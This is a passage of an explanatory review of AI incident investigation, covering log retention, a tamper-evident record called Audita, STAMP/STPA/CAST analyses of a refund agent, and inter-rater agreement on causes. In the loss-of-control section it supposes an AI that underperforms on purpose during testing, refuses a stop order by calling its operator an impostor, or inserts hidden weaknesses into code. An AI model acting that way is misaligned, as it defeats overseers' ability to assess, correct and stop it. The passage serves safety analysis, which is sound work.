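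Sidhu and colleagues would also replace open-ended questions about the likely cause with a list of options, such as faults in the data, the model, the system, the context of use or the company's governance. The governance option would cover the company decisions that Ezell and colleagues' categories leave out.

These laws all leave out many informative events. EchoLeak probably would not have qualified under any of them, because researchers reported it before any known harm and it doesn't resemble the four events on California's list.

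### Privacy and the limits of retention

Companies delete much of the evidence on a schedule. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers not to store those customers' data unless the law required it.

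Suppose the bill-paying agent sends money to the wrong account in January, and the user finds out in March when the electricity company threatens to cut off the supply. If logs are deleted after 30 days, the log of that payment no longer exists. The bank's records would show the payment but not whether the agent misread the bill or a hidden instruction changed the account number.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They would keep logs for longer from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account, and would limit who can opt out of storage. This seems better than keeping everything for years, because it intrudes most on users' privacy where a mistake could do serious harm. However, developers would need to be able to tell in advance which uses those are.

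Keeping logs for longer puts more personal data at risk. Replacing names with codes or combining many users' records only partly protects sensitive information, since attackers can sometimes recover it. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to obtain informed consent or anonymise data rigorously, and to process as little sensitive data as possible. They acknowledge that this can leave logs without enough detail to trace an incident.

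Companies are also discouraged from keeping records because they don't know what legal liability the records might create. Even a company willing to share its records has no dedicated, secure channel for doing so. A regulator that sees the full evidence may lack the technical staff to interpret it, and if no one else sees it, the public has little means of checking the regulator's conclusions.

### A record that exposes tampering

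A log is weak evidence in a dispute over blame if the company that produced it could have altered it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a record that makes tampering visible and a method for calculating responsibility from that record. The system, also called Audita, is for groups of AI agents that direct machines, such as robots in a warehouse. After an accident there, the vendor, the operator and the insurer may blame one another.

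Audita works in four steps:

1. Each agent signs its messages with a secret digital key. A message also lists the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it should have.
2. At regular intervals, a recorder computes a short code from all the messages since the last one and links it to the previous code. The companies and the regulator all hold the codes. Anyone who altered an old message would produce a mismatch.
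3. After an incident, Audita discards commands whose intended effects never contributed to the outcome.
4. It searches the remaining messages for minimal sets that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different, then re-runs the events to check.

Responsibility is a number between 0 and 1. For a set of causes *X*, tested while another set of messages *W* stays as it was, the grade is

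*ρ* = 1 / (number of messages in *X* + number of messages in *W*).

Audita gives a command a grade of 1 if changing that command alone would have prevented the accident. If two robots each received a command that was enough to cause the accident, both commands would have had to change to prevent it, so each command gets ½. Audita can also grade an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt. It separately records whether an agent broke a duty, so an agent that followed its rules can be a cause without being at fault.

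Du and Chen tested the method on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. They measured error as the distance between the calculated grades and the true ones. The version of Audita that doesn't need the correct answers had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita identified none. The language models always named one, although their instructions allowed them to answer "none". Forged messages did not change Audita's verdicts, but when Du and Chen removed the signatures, the same forgeries made Audita identify an innocent party as the culprit in all 450 trials.

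Du and Chen defined true responsibility with the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so these results show only that Audita applies the theory accurately. Engineers or courts might divide the blame differently. Audita's findings of fault also depend on which duties the operator has registered. When Du and Chen changed only those duties, the findings changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

Much of Audita's advantage comes from re-running events. On 184 logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language models. Exact re-runs require fixed software and model versions, and companies that use a commercial model over the internet usually can't guarantee these. With such models, Audita can only estimate how often a change would have prevented the harm.

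Audita also assumes that nobody steals the keys and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign too much to anyone. They ran all their tests in simulation, without physical robots or systems in commercial use.

In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, a record like this would mainly strengthen the activity log. It could prove that one agent sent a command and another acted on it, but an investigator would still need to find out whether the command came from a flaw in training, a misleading email or a misreading. The conflict with privacy would also remain, because routine deletion after 30 days could leave the same gaps as deliberate tampering. When messages are missing, Audita gives a range for each agent's responsibility instead of a single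 figure.

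## Analysing the control structure instead of sorting causes

To sort causes, an investigator first has to find a flaw. Some accidents have none, because every part did what its designers intended. An investigator can analyse these accidents with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Nancy Leveson's model of accidents as a loss of control. The investigator maps who or what was supposed to keep the system safe, then finds out why that control was inadequate.

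### Accidents in which nothing failed

*Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) describes one of Leveson's examples, a training exercise for two fighter pilots. One pilot was supposed to fire a dummy missile at the other's aircraft. The pilot selected the tube with the dummy and fired, but the plane launched a live missile. An antenna was blocking the selected tube, and the plane's software substituted another missile whenever a tube was blocked. The pilot had made the right choice, and the software had followed its rule.

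Software also contributed to an Airbus A320 crash that Thomas (2017) describes in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*. Thrust reversers help a plane stop on the runway. To prevent them from opening in the air, the software kept them closed until each main landing gear strut carried 6.3 tons and the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. The landing was unusual, and the reversers did not open until nine seconds after touchdown. The software also stopped the pilots from overriding it, and the plane overran the runway, crashed and caught fire.

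In STAMP, control means keeping a process within safe limits. The controller can be a person, program or organisation, and anything it does to influence the process is a control action. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, USENIX, December 2024) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. The A320's software had all four, but its model was too crude, because a plane can be on the runway before those two conditions hold.

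STAMP also covers accidents in which a part breaks. In software, though, engineers at Google think that most unexpected outages come from interactions between working parts (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). *STPA for Software Systems*, the conference workshop summary in which they make this claim, gives no figures to support it.

### STPA, before an accident

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a four-step method for applying STAMP to a system that hasn't yet had an accident. The *STPA Handbook* argues that developers can use it to find problems that people previously discovered only once a system was running.

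An online shop might let an AI agent issue refunds. The agent reads the customer's message and the order record, then either sends a refund to the payment system or declines.

The analyst begins by listing the losses that the people affected want to prevent. The handbook's examples, which the Eclipse Foundation reproduces, range from loss of life to loss of customer satisfaction. The shop's losses might be paying money it doesn't owe and failing to pay customers what they are owed.

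The analyst then identifies hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. This is stricter than the OECD's definition, under which an agent's unnecessary permission to delete records is a hazard. In STPA, that permission would be a possible cause of a hazard. The shop has one hazard when a refund it doesn't owe is waiting for payment, and another when a customer is owed a refund and none is on its way. Someone can still cancel the wrong payment or send the missing one, so there is still time to prevent the loss.

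In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a map of who or what directs each process and what feedback each controller receives. For the shop, it might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer regulator | Senior managers | Refund deadlines, fines | Complaints |
| Senior managers | Support manager | Budget, targets for speed | Quarterly accounts |
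| Support manager | AI agent | Refund rules, suspension of the agent | Weekly count of closed requests |
| AI agent | Payment system | Issue refund | Order record, which lists completed refunds |

The third step is to work out when each control action would be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four possibilities, which apply to "issue refund" as follows:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
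|---|---|
| The agent doesn't issue a refund when it should | A customer returns a faulty kettle and gets nothing |
| The agent issues a refund when it shouldn't | The agent has already refunded the kettle |
| The agent issues a refund too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked that the parcel contains the kettle |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The shop promises a weekly credit until a late order arrives, and the agent stops before it arrives or continues afterwards |

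A single payment has no duration, so the last row matters only because this shop also gives weekly credits. An analyst can turn each row into a requirement, such as "the agent must not refund the same item twice".

The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. Falzone and Sloss describe four places to look. For a duplicate refund, they suggest these possibilities:

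- The controller behaves wrongly. The agent sees the first refund and issues another anyway.
- The feedback is wrong or missing. The order record doesn't show the first refund.
- A control action never arrives. The agent cancels a refund to replace it with a corrected one, but the payment system doesn't receive the cancellation.
- The controlled process behaves wrongly. The payment system pays one request twice.

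The analyst would then work out the missing feedback in detail. Suppose the payment system sends refunds overnight, and the order record shows them only after that. The agent promises a customer a refund in the morning. By the afternoon the customer has received nothing and writes again. This starts a new conversation, so the agent's input doesn't include the earlier one. The agent reads a record with a valid return and no refund, and issues a second refund. The agent, the record and the payment system have all worked as designed. Both refunds are pending until night, but nobody receives a list of them, and the support manager's report shows two requests closed quickly.

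### The same refund in three categories

An analyst using Ezell and colleagues' scheme would also find useful causes here. The system factor is scaffolding that shows the agent only completed refunds and none of its earlier conversations. The contextual factor is the order record, which was out of date when the customer wrote again. The cognitive error is less clear. An analyst could call it an error of understanding, because the agent treated the absence of a recorded refund as proof that none was pending. But that conclusion was reasonable if nothing in the agent's input mentioned the delay, and an analyst who expects to find an error may record one even if the agent made none.

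The support manager's report doesn't fit any of the categories, because it isn't part of the agent or a condition of this conversation. Yet a report on pending refunds could have revealed the problem the same day.

The three categories are more useful than STPA when the agent itself misbehaved. STPA puts every such case under "the controller behaves wrongly", whereas Ezell and colleagues' four functions distinguish an agent that overlooked the first refund from one that saw it and chose to issue another. An analyst could therefore use STPA to map the system and the four functions to examine the agent. The three categories also make it easier to count causes across many incidents, because each control structure is specific to one system.

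### CAST, after an accident

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) uses the same model to investigate an accident that has already happened. Suppose the shop discovers after three months that it has paid hundreds of duplicate refunds. The investigation has five parts:

1. The investigators establish what was lost, which hazard led to it and what happened, without yet blaming anyone. They note every question the events raise, such as why nobody noticed for three months.
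2. They draw the control structure as it existed at the time, including the controls that should have prevented the hazard.
3. They examine each controller in turn: what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right given its information and the pressures on it.
4. They look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, cost pressure or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
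5. They recommend changes and decide who will make them and check that they work.

The third part differs most from asking "why?" until a root cause appears, because the investigators follow every controller instead of a single chain. The agent looked like a success to the support manager, for instance, who was meeting a target for speed. Complaints had also fallen, since customers who get their money twice rarely complain.

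In *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, Thomas uses an aircraft incident to question the idea of a single root cause. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew out in flight. Part of the floor collapsed and cut the control cables, but the pilot had taught himself to fly using only the engines and landed safely. An investigator could blame the door, the routing of the cables under the floor, or the people who approved the design. Two years later, a cargo door blew out of another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

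Companies use CAST for software too. Google uses it to review incidents, including one in which Google Maps showed the wrong city names.

### What STPA cost and found at Google

Google has used STPA on ordinary software for several years. One of its outages, in 2021, resembled the duplicate refund. A program called the rightsizer reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that consistently used less than its quota. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was much too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody. The new quota then took effect and caused a major outage.

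Engineers had worked hard on the rightsizer's calculations but understood its inputs less well. Falzone and Sloss say they have often found this imbalance when using STPA. They report that analysing one of Google's most complex systems takes "engineer-weeks", and that these analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage. Some needed only a quick fix, while others needed a careful redesign.

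These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Falzone and Sloss don't say how many of the scenarios would have happened, or how many Google's usual reviews would have caught. Their own company also promotes the method they describe.

The engineer-weeks don't seem to include the time it takes to learn the method. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that a three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most of those who came never tried STPA on their own systems. An earlier two-day course covered only control structures, but two days was still too short for people to learn how much detail to include. They needed practice and help from an expert.

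Leaving out detail also makes the method practical. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, while data-flow diagrams of the same kind of software can have more than 100. In one structure with only four boxes, the team immediately saw that a controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

### Applications to AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems to see how the method would have to change. The systems were an algorithm that predicts sepsis in premature babies, one that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and a group of image generators that artists use to make storyboards. To learn how people built and used them, Rismani met the sepsis project's developers, met monthly with two insulin researchers for eight months, and consulted image-model developers and artists in eight interviews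 and a workshop with 15 participants. She then carried out STPA's four steps for each system and checked the hazards she identified against published research and with experts.

The steps worked, but the team had to adapt them. The losses included creativity and privacy as well as life and money. An AI system's role could also change with its setting. The sepsis algorithm is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to use its warnings, the algorithm partly controls their decisions. A control structure that always showed the algorithm as a tool would leave this out.

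Testing the model alone would not have revealed some of the scenarios. A doctor who doesn't understand a sepsis warning might order the wrong test, even if the algorithm is accurate enough to pass an audit. In several cases, the people who trained a model had no way to give feedback to those who collected its data. Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of scenario that conventional STPA doesn't usually consider, in which retraining or a new use changes what a system can do before anyone updates the safeguards.

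The team turned these lessons into a guideline called PHASE. For image generators, they compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system could fail. They found that STPA was more structured and accounted for hazards from how a company organises development and builds a model into a product. However, none of the three cases involved an AI agent. The results also depend on the analyst's choices, and Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

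Later work covered more autonomous systems. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert hidden weaknesses into software. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports that he found STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

Barrett and colleagues wanted to connect two meanings of "loss of control". In STAMP, the term can describe any accident, including a duplicate refund. In AI safety, it usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They took the simplest control loop, in which people operate a system that contains an AI, and considered how an advanced AI could cause each part of the loop to fail. They put the results in a table that analysts can use as prompts.

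Some of the failures can happen without the AI misbehaving. A company may see that it should shut a system down but depend on it too heavily to do so. A government may relax its rules after a few years without accidents, although it was only lucky. In other cases, the operators' model of the AI is wrong. They may underestimate its capabilities, perhaps because it performed badly on purpose during testing. An AI could also refuse an order to stop by claiming that the person who gave it was an impostor.

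To try out the table, Barrett and colleagues imagined an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to apply and many of its rows relevant. The exercise shows that the prompts can generate scenarios, but not how likely the scenarios are or whether analysts who didn't write the table would find it as easy to use. The team left groups of interacting agents and detailed analysis of management and regulation for later work. A STAMP analysis can cover managers and regulators, but only if analysts choose to include them.

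### The missing organisational level

Ezell and colleagues' scheme has no category for management, incentives or regulators, since it dropped the upper levels of HFACS. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make an argument in *Unsafe at any AUC* that applies to the scheme, though they don't discuss it. They reviewed past disasters and found that people had often known about the danger and failed to act because of how their organisations worked.

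At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run by depositors, and the bank collapsed.

An AI developer could do the same. Suppose the refund agent's developer tests it, finds that it pays some customers twice, and loosens the test until the agent passes. Another developer releases an identical agent without thinking to test for double payments. When the two agents make this mistake, both incidents get the same labels under the three categories, even though the first developer needs to stop loosening tests that its agent fails and the second needs to add a test.

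Regulators can also contribute to accidents. Boeing argued that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it would work in the 737 MAX. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots weren't told about, and fatal accidents followed. A scheme that covers only the product could record the subsystem's design but not how the regulator assessed Boeing's evidence.

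Defenders of the three categories can reply that the scheme allows investigators to trace system factors back to organisations. Ezell and colleagues define a system factor as a choice in development or design, so an investigator can ask who made it and why. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, for instance, went from reward signals to the company's decision to release the model despite some testers' doubts. Starting from the agent also keeps the investigation close to what the evidence can show.

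This reply works only when the organisation's decision changed the agent. The support manager's weekly report didn't, and neither would a company's failure to answer complaints. The scheme also doesn't require anyone to trace a system factor further back, so a busy investigator may stop at the scaffolding. And if a database has no field for organisational causes, nobody can use it to find out how often a rushed release contributed to incidents.

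A fourth category for organisational factors would easily fix the last problem, but it wouldn't guarantee good answers. Kroll and colleagues warn that safety paperwork can become a ritual, and that it helps only if people use it to make decisions. Investigators could write "inadequate oversight" in the new field every time and learn nothing. They would need to name the decision, who made it and what information that person had, as in the third part of CAST.

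### Doubts about STAMP for AI

Kroll and colleagues think STAMP is promising for AI but are not sure it will be as useful there as in other fields, partly because developers specify much of an AI system's behaviour through examples instead of written procedures. Holthaus says that STPA can narrow the search for a problem at Google from millions of lines of code to a few hundred. An analyst could find the code that hides pending refunds in the refund agent's scaffolding this way, but the model's behaviour isn't written in lines of code that an analyst can read. An analyst can state that the agent must not refund an item twice, but has to test whether the agent follows that rule.

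Kroll and colleagues also ask whether the language of engineering is too narrow for social harms. "Loss of customer satisfaction" would cover both a customer annoyed by a delay and one whose refund the agent refuses because of how they write. The second customer has suffered discrimination. An analyst could list that as a separate loss, but only after recognising that it might happen.

The analysis can also create false confidence. It covers only what the analyst has drawn, and the more detailed the drawing, the easier it is to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. For example, the shop's control structure above leaves out the customers, so an analyst who relied on it might not consider that some of them could discover the delay and deliberately ask for a second refund.

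Safety researchers also disagree about whether adding controls makes a complex system safer or just more complex. The shop could require a manager to approve every refund, but this would slow refunds, and more customers would write twice. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who thinks new controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. Leveson prefers to redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise. For example, a payment system that rejected any second refund for the same item would prevent duplicates whether the agent had misread the record, the record was out of date or the customer was dishonest.

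## How consistently causes are classified

Two analysts who study the duplicate refund could easily disagree about whether the agent made an error of understanding or no error. If such disagreements are common, the number of cognitive errors in a database depends on who classified the incidents, and a developer who acts on the labels may fix the wrong thing. Researchers therefore ask several people to classify the same cases independently and measure how often they agree (inter-rater agreement).

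### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters choose the same label. But even raters who guess will agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often. Many papers call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect", but these labels are only a convention.

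Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied why twelve language models failed at school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Another model run, the "inspector", read each answer and looked for a failure called compositional collapse, in which a model notices a necessary detail and later drops or misuses it. Native speakers then judged a sample of the same answers. For the 142 answers that they considered wrong, the results were:

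| | Person: collapse | Person: no collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Inspector: no collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The inspector and the people agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7 per cent. Both reported collapse in 38 answers, and neither did in 34. Overall, the inspector reported collapse in 66.2 per cent of answers and the people in 36.6 per cent. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 45.7 per cent (0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 ≈ 0.457). Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09. Kappa was 0.93 for whether the final answer was right.

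Kappa can also be low when raters agree on most items. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of raters judged whether comments in reviews of scientific papers had enough evidence behind them. They agreed on 88 per cent of 583 comments, but kappa was only 0.12. Most comments got the same label, so chance would have produced agreement of about 86 per cent. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by uneven labels, was 0.86. Uneven labels don't explain Beesetty's low kappa, because raw agreement was also low and AC1 was 0.015.

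### What caused the disagreement

Beesetty's results suggest that reasons for failure can be classified with some consistency. Beesetty asked a second native speaker of each language to judge the same 142 answers. On the 121 answers that the second group didn't mark as unclear, the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.66. The model that had served as the inspector then judged the answers again, using the instructions written for people. Its kappa with the second group was 0.64 on the 106 answers for which both gave a definite label.

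Most of the disagreement therefore came from the instructions. The original instructions defined collapse more broadly and required the inspector to search every answer for evidence of each type of failure, which may have made it more likely to find some. Both groups of people also saw the same example of collapse, so they may have agreed partly because they shared a narrow reading of the term.

Another weakness of the original procedure was that it checked for the categories in a fixed order and gave each failure only the first label that matched, although half of the failures contained evidence for more than one. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when the procedure checked for it first. When Beesetty checked first for "reasoning drift", in which a late error spoils a solution that began correctly, drift became the most common failure in eleven of them. Across all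 possible orders, collapse accounted for between 26 and 76 per cent of failures.

Analysts who sort cognitive errors into four functions face the same problem. Recording only the earliest function that failed would help them agree, but it would make errors in observation and understanding look more common than errors in decision-making. Recording every function that failed would avoid this bias.

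Some of the disagreement came from faulty translations. In two problems about dogs, the Bengali and Chinese versions left out that some of the puppies had spots, so models that reasoned correctly from the translation reached an answer that didn't match the official one. The inspector recorded collapse in 27 of these 32 cases, while the two groups of people recorded it in 4 and 8. Beesetty found the missing words by looking at where the raters disagreed most.

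### The MIT pilot

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with human experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and classified the incidents using five taxonomies. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for every rating, and the study compared the models' labels with these.

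| Taxonomy | Agreement between the two experts | Models with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of ten types of harm | Weighted kappa 0.31 | Several matched or exceeded the experts |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Much worse than the experts; four of the eight below chance |
| Cause (three ratings per incident) | Percentage of identical labels | All eight comfortably above the experts |
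| Domain (7 kinds of risk) | Percentage of identical labels | Most close to the experts |
| Subdomain (24 kinds of risk) | Percentage of identical labels | Those below the experts were about one incident short |

Weighted kappa suits ordered ratings because it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the version MIT used, a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement.

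The models' success on causes is less impressive than it looks, because they were applying the MIT causal taxonomy, whose fields are much broader than Ezell and colleagues' categories. MIT also didn't correct these percentages for chance agreement. Most incidents in the database probably involve systems already in use, so two raters would often agree on the timing without reading closely.

The comparison also favours the models, because the experts' score falls whenever the two disagree, but a model can still match the label they eventually agreed on. A model that beats the experts' score therefore isn't necessarily better than either expert. Popchanovska and colleagues had a model and two people sort responses to incidents, and compared the model directly with each person. Kappa was 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each person, and 0.76 between the two people. The researchers caution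 that this agreement doesn't establish that every label is correct.

To improve the results on the EU AI Act, MIT had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same label in 94 per cent of repeated runs on average, compared with 69 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent.

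However, MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had inspired them, so the test can't show whether the instructions are clearer in general or just fit those ten cases. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has the same limitation. It refined the instructions for a model that identifies which work tasks an incident involved, and the model's kappa with human labels rose from 0.76 to 0.97, but both values came from the same 100 incidents. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking performance later.

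Ten cases would be too few even without this problem. Where each incident has one label, a single changed label moves the agreement by 10 percentage points. The uncertainty in kappa is larger still. Its standard error is roughly

√(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, *p*ₑ the chance agreement and *n* the number of cases. If raters agree on 80 per cent of cases and chance would give 50 per cent, kappa is 0.6. With ten cases, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.5 either way, so the true value could be anywhere from poor to nearly perfect. With 100 cases, the margin is about 0.16. The pilot could reveal a serious fault, such as models that couldn't tell the EU's risk levels apart, but it can't rank models that scored within an incident or two of each other.

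### How researchers reach higher figures

Several studies report much better agreement about causes. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs by AI systems that test computers for security weaknesses. Two of the researchers started with the same 60 runs and separately listed every cause they saw in each. They then compared notes, clarified the categories that overlapped and consolidated their labels into nine causes. They translated their original labels into these nine causes and calculated kappa for each, which averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

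When two researchers applied the finished list to all 291 failed runs, their average agreement was 0.65. This is a better guide to how the list works in use than the earlier, higher figure, which came from the runs that shaped the list. A third expert then joined them to discuss the disputed cases, which they settled by majority vote.

Consolidation can raise kappa even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose two analysts classify 100 errors by agents. The numbers here are invented:

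| | Analyst B: observation | Analyst B: understanding | Analyst B: decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: observation | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Analyst A: understanding | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Analyst A: decision-making | 3 | 3 | 34 |

The raters agree on 64 of 100 errors, compared with 34 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.45. Most of their disagreements are between observation and understanding. If those two functions are merged, the raters agree on 88 errors, compared with 52 expected by chance, and kappa rises to 0.75. The merged category is more reliable but less useful to an engineer.

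Discussion and voting have a stronger effect. Once raters have talked through every disagreement, their final labels agree completely, however much they disagreed at first. A majority vote produces the same final label whether three experts all agreed or split two to one. Both are reasonable ways to settle on a label, and discussion can expose an oversight, but only the agreement before discussion shows whether another team would reach the same result. Yu and colleagues report their figures from before the third expert joined. A database could keep this information by recording the split, much as the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme marks some labels as only "potential".

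Broad categories also help raters classify causes consistently. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 incidents at services that run AI models into four causes, such as infrastructure failures and operational failures. Two raters tested and refined draft rules on about a fifth of the incidents before five engineers labelled the whole set. A check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

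*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00, which means perfect agreement, because a second rater matched the author's labels on all 20 incidents in a sample. With so small a sample, two raters who agree on only 86 per cent of cases in the long run would still match on all 20 about one time in twenty. The second rater had also written a work that the paper cites, so the two may have thought alike.

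Even when raters really agree, their label may omit what went wrong in the system. Two of the 20 incidents involved legal advice or citations that an AI system had invented. Both raters classified these incidents by their consequence, legal liability, although they could have classified them by mechanism, as hallucination.

Harms seem easier to classify than causes. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Before they discussed their labels, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. News reports usually describe the harm, but coders often have to infer the failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers 487 records, reports no agreement figures, although it flags cases where the agent's causal role is debatable.

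### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Some researchers set a narrower task that avoids categories. The analyst reads the record of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the step at which the run went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs by three agent systems. Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled the runs. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. They then reviewed the doubtful cases together until they all agreed.

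Which step is to blame also depends on the definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, approves it two steps later. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker approved the fact. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from an older benchmark, Who&When, in which the step to blame is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Under that definition, the agent that invented the fact is to blame if a correct fact would have been enough. Two careful annotators could therefore choose different steps without either making a mistake.

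The task is hard for automated methods. The best method Chen and colleagues tested could re-run the system and had the correct answer to the original task. On average, it identified the right agent in 67 per cent of runs and the right step in 33 per cent. Their results also support keeping full logs. A similar method that could not re-run the system identified the right step 30 per cent of the time with the complete record, but only 17 per cent when the researchers removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

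Jin and colleagues trained a small network to identify the decisive step in the record, using the internal activity of a language model as it reads that record. They compared this method, ReCast, with several others on four benchmarks, two of which have two parts. The table shows how often ReCast and a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the labelled step.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
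|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, handcrafted | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | 54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro | 64% | 91% |

The high scores on the last two benchmarks have at least two explanations. ReCast trained on other runs from those same benchmarks, whereas for the first four rows it trained on a separate collection. The decisive steps in the last two must also be easier to find, because GPT-5.6 Luna did much better on them too, without such training. A score of 91 per cent on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new company's agent.

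Every score also measures agreement with the benchmark's labels. If annotators initially disagreed about a step, a method gets no credit for choosing the alternative they rejected, even if that choice is defensible. A shortlist may be more useful to an investigator than a single answer. On the Captain-Agent runs, ReCast's top five steps included the labelled step 78 per cent of the time.

### Reliability tests of HFACS

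Aviation researchers have argued about the same problem for much longer. The largest test of HFACS, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013), is favourable overall. In it, 125 people classified 95 causes taken from real accident reports. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.79 when they chose among only the four levels and 0.67 when they chose among all 19 categories. It was highest for the physical environment and for failures to correct a known problem (both 0.82), and lowest for decision errors (0.46). It was also low for skill-based errors (0.56) and three of the four supervision categories (0.49 to 0.53). On one item, 36 per cent of coders chose failure to correct a known problem and 34 per cent chose inadequate supervision.

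The test was easier than a real investigation. In the journal version of the study, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) explain that the coders had just attended a two-day HFACS workshop and that the list contained exactly five causes for each category. The coders also didn't have to read an accident report and decide what the causes were. Shappell and Wiegmann, who created HFACS, co-wrote the journal version.

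A test with whole accidents went much worse. It used DOD-HFACS, the American armed forces' version of the system, which adds 147 detailed codes. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) asked 123 naval aviators, who had received two hours of hands-on practice, to find the causes of one of two accidents. O'Connor's threshold for agreement was strict, since about 89 per cent of the aviators had to give the same answer. Agreement passed it for most of the codes that a majority rejected, but for none of the codes that at least half of the aviators chose. There were seven such codes for the first accident and nine or ten for the second. Two experts had selected 21 codes for the first accident, and the aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on only six.

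Most of the 147 codes obviously don't apply to any given accident, so raters can agree on nearly all of them and still disagree about what caused the crash. Averaging agreement over all the codes hides this disagreement.

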